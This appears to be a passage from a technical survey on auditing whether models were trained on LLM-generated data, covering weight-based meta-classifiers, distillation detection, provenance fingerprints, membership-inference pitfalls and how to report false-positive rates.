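It is odd that subtracting a reference $R$ helps at all. For probes $U$, $(W - R)U = WU - RU$, so in the two simpler views the subtraction only shifts every model's response by the same amount, which a meta-classifier could learn for itself. When Shin and colleagues let it learn such a shift, starting from zero, accuracy on ResNet stayed at 91.1%. The raw weights evidently contain the information, but training fails to find it unless the part that all the models share is removed.

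An auditor doesn't need the pre-trained model for this. Starting the learned reference from the family's average instead of the pre-trained weights changed accuracy by at most 0.32 points. She also doesn't need a list of which models belong to which family. The researchers pooled 2,988 vision transformers with the same architecture but three different ancestors, and a standard clustering algorithm sorted them without a mistake. She does need to sort them correctly, because accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points when 5% of the training models came from the wrong family.

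### Subject and origin

All these methods recover what the training data was about. Horwitz and colleagues took this furthest, using 10,000 versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, each fine-tuned on five to ten pictures of one kind of object or animal. They trained ProbeX to map a model's weights to CLIP's representation of the subject's name. ProbeX could identify subjects that none of its training models had covered, with 89.8% accuracy when choosing among 30 such subjects and 50.5% among 150. Heo and colleagues raised the 150-subject accuracy to 98.0%.

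An auditor may want to identify the LLM that wrote the data in the same way, even when her reference models don't cover that LLM. But the method relies on CLIP, which already places similar subjects close together, and it's hard to see what would do that for the writing styles of LLMs. The method is limited even for image models. In preliminary tests, ProbeX did not recover classes from the CIFAR-100 classifiers when those classes were absent from its training.

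The savings also depend on somebody else having documented the models. Shin and colleagues trained their meta-classifier on around 700 classifiers per family, and they knew what each had learned because they used a benchmark built for the purpose. Heo and colleagues cite an estimate that about 23% of the models on Hugging Face have missing or incomplete documentation, and a developer who documents a model may still not mention that an LLM wrote some of the data. To audit origin, someone would probably have to fine-tune several hundred related models with known shares of synthetic text, which would undo the savings. Adapters would reduce this work. The common LoRA type stores the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, so fine-tuning adjusts far fewer numbers, and the Stable Diffusion models were of this type. But every model in these three studies generates or classifies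 images, and Shin and colleagues call language models the most promising next step.

### Testing for a particular teacher

An LLM provider who suspects a breach of its terms has a narrower question, which may need no reference models at all. Did this model learn from ours? Training a smaller "student" model to imitate a "teacher" is called distillation. In its classic form, the student minimises

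$$(1 - \lambda)\,\ell_{\text{hard}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{soft}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{hard}}$ measures the student's errors on the true labels, $\ell_{\text{soft}}$ measures how far its output probabilities are from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets how much the teacher counts.

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, assume that the auditor has the student's weights but can only query the candidate teachers. She also lacks the training data. For image classifiers, their procedure is as follows:

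1. The auditor trains a generator to produce images that the student classifies with high confidence. The images must also match the averages and variances of internal activations that the student recorded during its own training.
2. She sends these images to the student and to every candidate teacher.
3. For each teacher, she computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output probabilities and the student's on every image, and averages the reciprocals. Close agreement gives a high score.
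4. She names the teacher with the highest score.

The images work much like tuned queries, except that the auditor optimises them on the target instead of on a set of reference classifiers. The researchers tested the method on students distilled in three different ways, with four candidate teachers on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and three on ImageNet. The table shows how often, in percent, the method identified the right teacher, and how often the auditor would do so with real images from the training distribution.

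| Images sent | CIFAR-10, generated | CIFAR-10, real | ImageNet, generated | ImageNet, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 45 | 47 | 56 |
| 10 | 86 | 65 | 66 | 77 |
| 100 | 87 | 95 | 75 | 91 |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 33% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the easier dataset, ten generated images work far better than ten real ones, but real images catch up as their number grows. On ImageNet, real images work better regardless of how many are used.

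The method also worked on ten public image generators distilled from three larger ones. The auditor gives the student and the teachers an empty prompt and the same random starting noise, then compares the pictures. With 50 pictures, the method always ranked the right teacher first. Shi and colleagues attribute this success partly to the inclusion of empty prompts in distillation.

Like the four-LLM audit of film-review classifiers, such a test always picks a candidate, even if there was no teacher. Shi and colleagues therefore also tried a yes-or-no version on the image generators, pairing each student separately with its true teacher and with two wrong ones. It was right for 86% of the 30 pairs with 50 pictures and 80% with 100, compared with 67% for always answering "no".

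When distillation was weak ($\lambda$ below 0.5), a student's outputs could be as far from its teacher's as from those of an independently trained network, and the rule for choosing a teacher failed. This would be a problem for auditing a spam filter made by fine-tuning BERT on LLM-written emails. The developer uses the LLM's text but not its output probabilities, so $\lambda$ is zero. The auditor would also have to make the LLM classify spam before comparing the two models, and BERT doesn't store the activation statistics that the image generator has to match. Shi and colleagues leave language models to future work.

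### Expert signatures

In LLM distillation, the student usually learns from text answers that the teacher generated. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, look for traces of this in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, some layers contain many small sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers record how often the router picks each expert for mathematics, code and other subjects, and how often it picks each pair of experts together. They suppose that a student inherits these routing patterns from its teacher.

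Many LLMs have no experts, and outsiders can't see the routing of those that sit behind an interface. The auditor therefore builds a stand-in. She collects the hidden model's answers to 280 prompts and fine-tunes an open mixture-of-experts model on them, then reads the stand-in's routing instead. Since the numbering of experts is arbitrary, she tries to match the experts of the two models as well as possible before she measures the distance between their routing patterns. The score is

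$$s = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_{\text{spec}} + d_{\text{collab}}),$$

where $d_{\text{spec}}$ is the distance for single experts and $d_{\text{collab}}$ the distance for pairs. A higher score points to distillation. The whole test needs one or two extra fine-tuning runs for each comparison, on a model with 16 billion parameters but very little text.

The only teacher in the experiments was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 685 billion parameters. For each of nine datasets, the researchers trained two seven-billion-parameter students, one with distillation and one without. Using the students' real routing, the method correctly identified the distilled student in eight of the nine pairs and failed on one set of programming problems. Li and colleagues report this as 94%, the average over four subject areas of unequal size. With stand-ins for the students as well, the method was correct for all nine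 pairs.

Nine pairs can't establish much. A rival that learns the teacher's style from its text was right for seven of them, and one that only compares text embeddings was right for six. (Li and colleagues give this last method an average of 54%, but its scores for the four areas average 79%.)

It's also doubtful that the method detects inherited routing. A stand-in learns only from a model's written answers, so whatever distinguishes the nine pairs in the best-performing version must be in the text. The stand-ins' routing may just be a good way to compare texts. Li and colleagues suggest that the result improved because both stand-ins had the same architecture, which is also consistent with this explanation.

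A provider would need more than these results before accusing anyone of distillation. It would have one suspect model and no undistilled version to compare it with, so it would need a threshold for deciding whether the model was distilled. The experiments also used only one teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so they can't show whether a student of some other reasoning model would look just as much like a student of DeepSeek-R1.

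### Comparing a model's text with a suspected source

The owner of a dataset can sometimes audit a model without a list of teachers. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* describes a hypothetical dispute between an online clinic and a developer. The clinic owns real conversations between patients and doctors, and the developer has fine-tuned an LLM on 7,000 of them but claims to have used only conversations written by ChatGPT. Synthetic data would clear the developer, so the clinic has to show that the training data came from people.

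Membership inference gives the wrong answer in this case. In a trial with a four-billion-parameter model, the stolen conversations looked less like training data than the ChatGPT conversations did, and the gap was widest after the developer had paraphrased the stolen ones. A likely reason is that ChatGPT's text is simpler and more predictable, so a model predicts it well whether or not it was in the training set.

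The proposed alternative, Distribution Provenance Audit, compares whole collections of text and needs only the model's written answers. The auditor first draws out text that resembles the fine-tuning data. She starts with blank questions, because even a model that wasn't trained on the clinic's conversations might imitate them if prompted with them. For a model that continues text instead of answering questions, she uses openings such as "however". She then turns an answer into a vector, adds a little random noise, converts the result back into text and uses that as the next prompt. Repeating these steps gradually covers more of what the model tends to write about.

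Next, she scores every word by

$$r(w) = \sqrt{f_D(w)}\,\log\frac{f_D(w)}{f_L(w)},$$

where $f_D(w)$ is the word's frequency in the collection and $f_L(w)$ its frequency in general language. Suppose one word makes up 1% of a collection and another 0.01%, and both are a hundred times as frequent there as elsewhere. The logarithm is 4.6 for both, but the square root gives the common word a score of 0.46 and the rare one 0.046, which keeps chance appearances of rare words from dominating.

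These scores enter the comparison twice. The auditor measures how much the distribution of scores differs between two collections, which gives a lexical divergence $\gamma$. She also groups texts by meaning, gives more weight to texts with many high-scoring words, and measures how well the groups match, which gives a semantic similarity $m$ between 0 and 1. The final similarity is

$$\Delta = \frac{m}{e^{k\gamma}},$$

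with a constant $k$ that sets how heavily differences in vocabulary count. Two collections must therefore match in both meaning and wording to score highly. To allow for chance, she resamples both collections many times and reports that the model used the data only if the lower end of the 95% confidence range is above a threshold.

The measure behaves as intended on the datasets themselves. Paraphrased clinic conversations scored 0.97 against the originals, and a separate sample of clinic conversations scored 0.99. ChatGPT's conversations had a semantic similarity of 0.73, which the vocabulary term reduced to 0.59. That is just below the 0.6 threshold for datasets, so the case that matters most in the dispute passed only narrowly. The study reports that the full audit beat existing methods on medical and legal tasks and withstood paraphrasing and distillation. The models had 2.8 to 8 billion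 parameters, which makes them much larger than DistilBERT but still small for LLMs.

Some of the evidence may be easy to erase. "ChatDoctor" was among the words that best identified the clinic's data and that survived in the models' answers after paraphrasing and distillation. It is also the name of the public dataset containing the conversations, and a careful developer could remove such a word with search and replace. Other words, such as "consult" and "query", reflect how the doctors write and would take more effort to hide.

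The audit needs no reference models, but it does need a sample from the suspected source. The clinic can use its own conversations, and an LLM provider could presumably use its own model's output, though the provider would also have to check that text from other LLMs on the same topics scores clearly lower. The audit wouldn't help the buyer of a spam filter, because a filter writes no text to sample.

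### Tools that inspect the data instead

An auditor who could see the training data could look for synthetic text directly. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for developers who want to screen a collection of texts before training on it. The score measures how far the collection differs from a sample of clean human text in the variety of its vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. It allows for correlations between these three measures.

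The evidence so far is slight, as Myakala and colleagues acknowledge. In their main ranking test, they built 36 tiny collections from a handful of human sentences and repetitive templates. The score followed the share of synthetic text closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but vocabulary alone did better, at 0.97. They have not yet compared the score with established detectors of LLM-written text. Their threshold result is more useful. When they set the threshold from the same 15 clean documents that defined "normal" text, the method wrongly flagged 21% of clean legal documents, against a target of 5%. With a separate set of 100 clean documents, the rate fell to 4.4%.

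An auditor of a finished model usually can't run such a tool on the training data, because the developer holds that data. Running it on text drawn from a suspect LLM wouldn't help either, because all of that text is LLM-written, even if people wrote everything the model learned from. The tool could still be useful for screening the auditor's own material. Her "real" reference classifiers need training emails written by people, so she would want to check any collection gathered in the last few years.

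## When would an audit's verdict be wrong?

An audit of the firm's spam filter gives a false positive if it labels the filter synthetic when people wrote all the training emails, and a false negative if it misses a filter that was trained on LLM text. No audit can avoid every error, because the two training histories can sometimes produce the same filter. Most other errors come from how the auditor chose her reference classifiers or measured her accuracy.

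### When the firm worked differently from the auditor

An outside auditor has to guess which LLM the firm used. To test wrong guesses, Wu and colleagues audited film-review classifiers trained on single-LLM mixtures, using reference classifiers trained on a different LLM's reviews. Most of these audits did about as well as when the LLMs matched, presumably because LLMs write alike. But part of the trace is specific to each LLM, and an audit based on a wrong guess misses that part. The auditor can't know whether her guess is one of the few that work badly. Wu and colleagues recommend training the reference classifiers on text from several LLMs.

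They also repeated these tests with an auditor whose human text differed from the targets'. The targets were trained on IMDB reviews, while the auditor used 10,662 short texts from Rotten Tomatoes, and the audits again did about as well as before. This is fairly strong evidence that the audits weren't just detecting long training texts. The auditor's real classifiers had seen only short texts, whereas her synthetic ones had also seen LLM reviews, which were presumably longer. An audit that only detected length would have flagged the real targets too, and accuracy would have fallen to about 50%.

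Of the three tests, cutting each reference classifier's training data to a third did the most harm, doubling the error rate on all-synthetic review classifiers. Because the number of epochs stayed the same, the cut also reduced the number of parameter updates to a third. This was the only test in which the reference classifiers trained for a different length of time than the targets.

The reference classifiers used the same learning rate and number of epochs as the targets, but a real firm could keep these settings secret. Suppose the auditor's confidence threshold is 0.94, and a filter trained on human emails gives the correct label of an LLM-written email a probability of 0.92. If longer training multiplied the filter's log-odds by 1.5, that probability would rise to 0.975, above the threshold. If this happened with enough emails, the audit would wrongly conclude that the filter was trained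 on synthetic emails. The digit classifiers of Oh and colleagues and the TrojAI detectors were both sensitive to unfamiliar training settings, so an auditor should vary these settings among the reference classifiers.

Wu and colleagues also matched the reference classifiers to the targets in composition, using all-synthetic references for all-synthetic targets and mixtures with the same range of shares for mixtures. A real auditor doesn't know which kind of target she has. If she uses all-synthetic reference filters to set an entropy threshold on human-written emails, she will probably miss most mixtures, because their predictions on human text have about the same entropy as those of filters trained only on real emails. She could train reference classifiers for every scenario and pool them, but nobody has reported how accurate the tuned audit would then be.

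### What an average accuracy can hide

The tuned audit was 96.2% accurate on single-LLM mixtures, but it could still have failed on most classifiers with a 10% share of synthetic text. The audit with LLM-written texts was 86.8% accurate and made enough errors to have possibly missed every classifier with a 10% or 20% share and most of those with a 30% share.

These are worst cases, but mistakes probably cluster at low shares. As the share shrinks, the two histories produce increasingly similar filters, until no method can separate them. The groups are also too small to settle whether mistakes cluster there. For each task and LLM, there were five targets with a 10% share, and an audit that detects only 55% of such classifiers would still find all five about one time in twenty. Wu and colleagues did not test shares below 10%, so their results don't show how well an audit would work on a filter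 for which an LLM wrote 5% of the emails.

The number of targets also overstates the amount of evidence. The 50 real spam filters in a test learned from random samples of one pool of about 7,750 emails. Each sample contained 4,000 emails, so any two filters had about half of their training emails in common. The overlap was about 27% for news and 12% for reviews. If something unusual about the pool misleads the audit, it can mislead it on many targets at once. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent cases,

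$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors on any two targets. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce 50 targets to about eight and a half. The actual correlation is unknown.

Repeating each experiment with five random seeds doesn't show how much the result would vary between firms, because every run used the same 100 targets. The error bars show only how much the result depends on chance in the auditor's work. Each task represents a single developer, with one pool of human text and one set of prompts.

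### Is it the LLM or something else in the text?

A meta-classifier learns any difference that separates its two groups of reference classifiers, and LLM authorship may not be the only one. For the film reviews, the LLMs worked from plot outlines of films the researchers had chosen, while the people who wrote for IMDB chose their own films and had no outlines. If the audit had learned to recognise classifiers trained on reviews that retell the plot, it would have scored well in the experiment, because the auditor and the developer had both used outlines. It would then wrongly flag a firm whose human reviewers often summarise plots.

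The news and spam tasks are a better test because each synthetic text paraphrased a human-written one from the same collection, so the subjects roughly matched. On four-LLM mixtures, the tuned audit did nearly as well on DistilBERT spam filters as on review classifiers, though less well on news. A difference in subject can't explain most of that success.

The audit may also partly detect chatty training data, because the spam prompts asked for informal, conversational emails. Wu and colleagues removed all the texts in which an LLM refused the task. LLMs presumably refuse to paraphrase the most offensive or fraudulent spam more often than the rest, in which case the synthetic filters were trained on less of it. A firm that had removed such emails from its human-written data for decency's sake might then fail the audit.

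Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, show how small a difference can produce a false accusation. They studied dataset inference, which tests whether an LLM treats a suspect collection as more familiar than comparable texts it has never seen. They took posts by a single blogger, shuffled them, fine-tuned an LLM on some of them for one epoch, and divided the rest into a suspect set and a comparison set. The LLM had seen neither set, so the test should have found nothing. Instead, it reported that the LLM had learned from the suspect posts, with a p-value of 0.002 when the researchers used five excerpts per post and below 0.001 when they used more. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance.)

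A small classifier trained on the text alone could barely tell the two sets apart, with an AUC of 52% to 59%. Zhao and colleagues explain that each post has its own subject and vocabulary, and that more excerpts per post make the difference between the sets easier to detect. The model did respond differently to the two sets, as the low p-value indicated, but training was not the cause.

Their remedy is to train two classifiers to separate the suspect texts from the comparison texts. One uses only the text, and the other also uses how the LLM responds to it. The result counts as evidence that the LLM was trained on the suspect texts only if the second classifier does better than the first.

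An auditor of spam filters can't copy this directly, because LLM authorship is itself a property of the text. She could add a control group of reference filters trained on human-written emails that differ in subject, period or tone, including emails paraphrased by people. If the audit flags these filters, it is detecting something other than LLM authorship. The wording alone should provide enough signal for an audit to pass this test. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase human texts, a classifier that only counted words told the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 76%, and a small transformer reached 99%. Words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" were much more common in GPT-4's versions.

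### Why LLM text can look like training data

A related error can affect an LLM provider that has kept its outputs and uses membership inference to check whether a suspect model learned from them. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) found in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* that many membership tests wrongly classify LLM-generated text as training data.

The researchers targeted GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters and public training data. On passages from Wikipedia, a simple test based on the model's loss had an AUC of 66% for telling training passages from unseen human-written ones. The researchers then gave other LLMs the first 30 tokens of each unseen passage and had them write the rest. The AUC fell to 39% with continuations by GPT-3.5 and to 20% with continuations by Llama 3.1. An AUC of 20% means that in four out of five comparisons, a text GPT-Neo had never seen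 looked more like training data than a passage it had trained on. When GPT-Neo wrote the text itself, the AUC of one of the more refined tests fell to 2%. As in the clinic's dispute with the developer, the likely reason is that LLM text is predictable, so its loss is low even if the model has never seen it.

Naseh and Mireshghallah name one exception, a test that divides the loss by the text's compressed size. It stayed between 65% and 96% on Wikipedia, and they don't know exactly why. Their results also contain a partial exception, a test that compares the target's loss with that of another language model. It stayed between 56% and 61% for text by GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models but failed badly for GPT-Neo's own text. This comparison removes some of the effect of how predictable a text is in general.

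Reference classifiers serve the same purpose in an audit for synthetic training data. High confidence on LLM-written texts suggests synthetic training data only if it exceeds the confidence of comparable classifiers trained on human text.

### Base models and emails of mixed origin

Wu and colleagues think their base models probably hadn't learned from LLM text, because the models all predate ChatGPT. A firm that builds a filter today may start from a newer model pre-trained on web data containing a lot of LLM text. Under a strict definition, every filter built on such a model is synthetic, even if people wrote all of the firm's emails. Auditors therefore have to state in their report whether the verdict covers only the fine-tuning data.

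If the auditor starts from the same base model, all her reference classifiers inherit the same pre-training, so that pre-training can't explain a difference between her two groups. Pre-training on LLM text doesn't teach a model which wording habits go with spam and which with legitimate mail, so it won't necessarily make a filter trained on real mail look as if it was trained on synthetic mail. It might still weaken the trace, for example by making every filter more confident about LLM text, but this is untested.

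The auditor's own human-written emails raise a similar problem. Enron-Spam was published in 2006, so it can't contain LLM text, but it is about twenty years older than the mail a firm would use now. Recent emails would be a closer match, but some of them will have come from an LLM. If a fifth did, her "real" reference filters would be trained on a mixture of human and LLM text, and she would probably miss firms whose training data had a similar share of LLM text.

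Many emails are also neither fully human-written nor fully generated. Someone may write an email and have an LLM correct the grammar, or a firm may machine-translate its Spanish emails. Naseh and Mireshghallah warn that translated and paraphrased text could mislead membership tests just as fully generated text could, though they did not test translations. Wu and colleagues count a paraphrase as synthetic, but the European Commission's template for training summaries exempts the use of AI to clean or enrich data. A provider could therefore correctly report no synthetic data and still fail an audit.

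A firm might also use an LLM only to label emails that people had written, so none of the text would be synthetic. But if the trace comes partly from how clearly an LLM separates spam from legitimate mail, the labels alone might produce some of it. An auditor could test her audit on such cases by training a few reference filters on corrected, translated and LLM-labelled emails.

A developer who knows how an audit works may try to hide the evidence it relies on. Good results on developers who weren't hiding anything don't show that the audit would still work in that case.

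### How often is a positive verdict right?

Even an accurate audit can be wrong about many of the filters it flags if most filters are real. Let $\pi$ be the share of synthetic filters among those audited, $t$ the true-positive rate (the share of synthetic filters that the audit flags) and $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of real filters that it flags). The share of positive verdicts that are right is

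$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Wu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 94.4% for the tuned audit across all three scenarios. Suppose it is equally accurate for synthetic and real filters, and an auditor examines 1,000 filters, of which 100 are synthetic. She flags about 94 of the synthetic filters but also about 50 of the 900 real ones, so only 65% of her positive verdicts are right. The table shows the same calculation for other shares of synthetic filters and for the audit with LLM-written texts, whose average accuracy was 86.8%.

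| Share of filters that are synthetic | Positive verdicts that are right, tuned queries | Positive verdicts that are right, LLM-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 42% |
| 1% | 15% | 6% |

The experiments all used equal numbers of real and synthetic targets, as in the first row. Nobody knows what share of commercial classifiers is synthetic, and for some tasks it may well be over half. An auditor with a specific reason for suspicion, such as a tip from a former employee, also starts with a higher probability that the target is synthetic than one who picks a classifier at random.

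How often a positive verdict is right depends heavily on how the audit's errors divide between real and synthetic filters, which overall accuracy doesn't show. An audit that flags 1% of real filters and 89.8% of synthetic ones has an average accuracy of 94.4%, and so does an audit that flags 10.2% of real filters and 99% of synthetic ones. If one filter in ten is synthetic, 91% of the first audit's positive verdicts are right, but only 52% of the second's. An auditor can usually choose between the two by moving the threshold.

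Researchers have made the same complaint about membership inference. Rezaei and Liu found in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) that published studies often left out the false-positive rate, and that the best attacks of the time could not achieve high accuracy while keeping that rate low. They considered this a serious obstacle because most records in the world are not in any given training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), which introduced LiRA, argues that researchers should report how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags at most 0.1% of non-members. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this standard. Wu and colleagues report only accuracy for their audits.

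Someone who screens many filters, such as the operator of a model marketplace, may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of positive verdicts that are false accusations. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wrapper that does this for existing membership tests. The wrapper is designed to work even though the estimates for different records depend on one another. Verdicts on different filters would also depend on one another, because they all rely on the same reference classifiers. If the auditor's threshold is too low by chance, she may accuse many innocent firms at once.

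### Can an auditor know her false-positive rate?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no membership test can provide convincing evidence against a large commercial model. To persuade a judge, the owner of some data $x$ must show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the developer had not used $x$. In other words, the owner needs the false-positive rate

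$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\big[T(f, x) \in S\big],$$

where $D_0$ is the developer's training set without $x$, $f$ is a model trained on it, $T$ is the test's score, and $S$ is the range of scores that leads to an accusation. Measuring this requires many models trained on $D_0$. The owner doesn't know what $D_0$ contains and couldn't afford to train the models anyway.

Owners therefore tend to run the test on other texts that the model can't have seen, such as news articles published after its training ended. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why this fails. Newer articles differ from older ones in subject, so the model may respond differently to them for that reason alone. The owner also measures how often the test flags unseen texts on one model, rather than how often it would flag $x$ across the possible models trained without it. Suppose half of all models trained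 without $x$ have a low loss on it, while all of them have a high loss on every other unseen text. The owner would then estimate a false-positive rate of zero when the true rate is 50%.

Comparing a published text with its own unpublished drafts can also give a wrong verdict, because publication affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list. A model trained on the web without any of her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", another name on the list, because many other pages mention Harry Potter.

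Reference classifiers partly answer this argument. A filter built on DistilBERT costs about seven cents to train, so an auditor can train many filters without synthetic data and count how many she wrongly flags. This tests many models, as the formula requires, rather than many texts on one model. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept membership tests in research settings where the experimenter can retrain the model.

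But the auditor still doesn't know the firm's data or procedure. In her case the rate depends on a human-only training history $h$, including the emails and the settings:

$$\text{FPR}(h) = \Pr_{C \sim h}\big[M(\varphi(C)) = 1\big].$$

She can measure this rate for every history she can imitate, but not for the firm's actual emails, so a low average over those histories doesn't rule out a high rate for the firm's emails. Using many different collections of email and reporting the highest rate among them would be more convincing, though even that doesn't bound the rate for a firm whose emails are unlike all of them.

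An auditor also needs enough real filters to estimate the false-positive rate. Wu and colleagues used the same 50 real targets per task in their tests of every LLM. Even if those targets had been independent and an audit had flagged none of them, the true false-positive rate could have been as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, an auditor would need to test 299 real filters without a false positive, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000. At the spam task's prices, 3,000 filters would cost $216 and take about two and a half days on one GPU. Collecting enough separate sets of human-written email would be much harder.

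The firm can run such tests as well. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a dispute in which an auditor tells a court that a firm used certain sensitive records. Membership tests often flag unused records that resemble a used one, so the firm can undermine the auditor's evidence by showing how badly her test does on similar records. An accused spam-filter firm could train new filters on its own human-written emails and show the court how many of them the audit flags. This seems a fair defence, and an auditor should welcome it, because it measures how often her audit wrongly flags a filter, which she can't measure herself. But the court would have to be sure that people had written those emails.

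Some tests avoid the problem by introducing randomness before training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher add a random string to an article and later rank the model's loss on that string among its losses on all the strings the publisher could have chosen. If the model never saw the chosen string, that string is no more likely than any other candidate to have one of the $k$ lowest of the $N$ losses. A test that flags such a rank therefore has a false-positive rate of at most $k/N$, whatever data the developer used. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks and verbatim extraction of long passages as sound evidence.

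Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, turn this into a practical audit. They hide a random sequence of invisible characters in documents, check whether a fine-tuned LLM completes it, and rank the result against the LLM's completions of unused sequences. The audit detected up to 96.7% of cases where an LLM had learned from marked documents, with no false positives. A spam filter doesn't generate text, so an auditor would have to rank its losses instead.

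An LLM provider could run a similar test without planting anything, because its outputs are already random. For each email it wrote for the firm, it could generate 99 alternatives with the same model, prompt and settings, then rank all 100 by the filter's loss. If the filter never learned from the original, the original should rank first about one time in a hundred. The effect that misled the tests of Naseh and Mireshghallah would not bias this ranking, because the same LLM wrote every candidate. The test would fail if the firm had kept only the best emails, because the originals would not be random draws. A buyer of the filter has no record of what the LLM wrote, so it has to rely on reference classifiers.

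### What a sound audit report would state

A report should first define its claim. "Synthetic" could mean that an LLM wrote some of the fine-tuning emails, or it could also include paraphrases, translations and the base model's training data. The report should describe the reference classifiers in enough detail for someone else to rebuild them, including the sources and dates of the human-written text, the LLMs and prompts, the base model and the range of training settings. It should also list what the auditor had to assume about the firm.

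The error rates should be measured on classifiers that were not used to tune the queries, train the meta-classifier or choose the threshold. The report should give separate rates for real and synthetic classifiers. It should also break down the false-positive rate by source of human text and the detection rate by share of synthetic text, and state how many independent collections each figure is based on. The same table should include control groups, such as filters trained on human paraphrases. The auditor should fix the threshold before she runs the target, and report any other audits she tried on it.

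For the spam filter, such a report might state that the audit flagged 1% of filters trained only on human text on average, and 4% for the worst collection of emails. It might add that the audit flagged 95% of filters trained on at least half synthetic text, but only 40% of those trained on a tenth, and that it flagged the firm's filter. Suppose a reader had thought there was a 10% chance that the firm used mostly synthetic text and a 90% chance that it used none. With the worst-case false-positive rate, the flag would raise the 10% to about 73%. That might justify asking the firm for its data records, but hardly a public accusation. If the audit had not flagged the filter, the report should state that the audit found no sign of synthetic data, and that it misses 60% of filters trained on one-tenth synthetic text.
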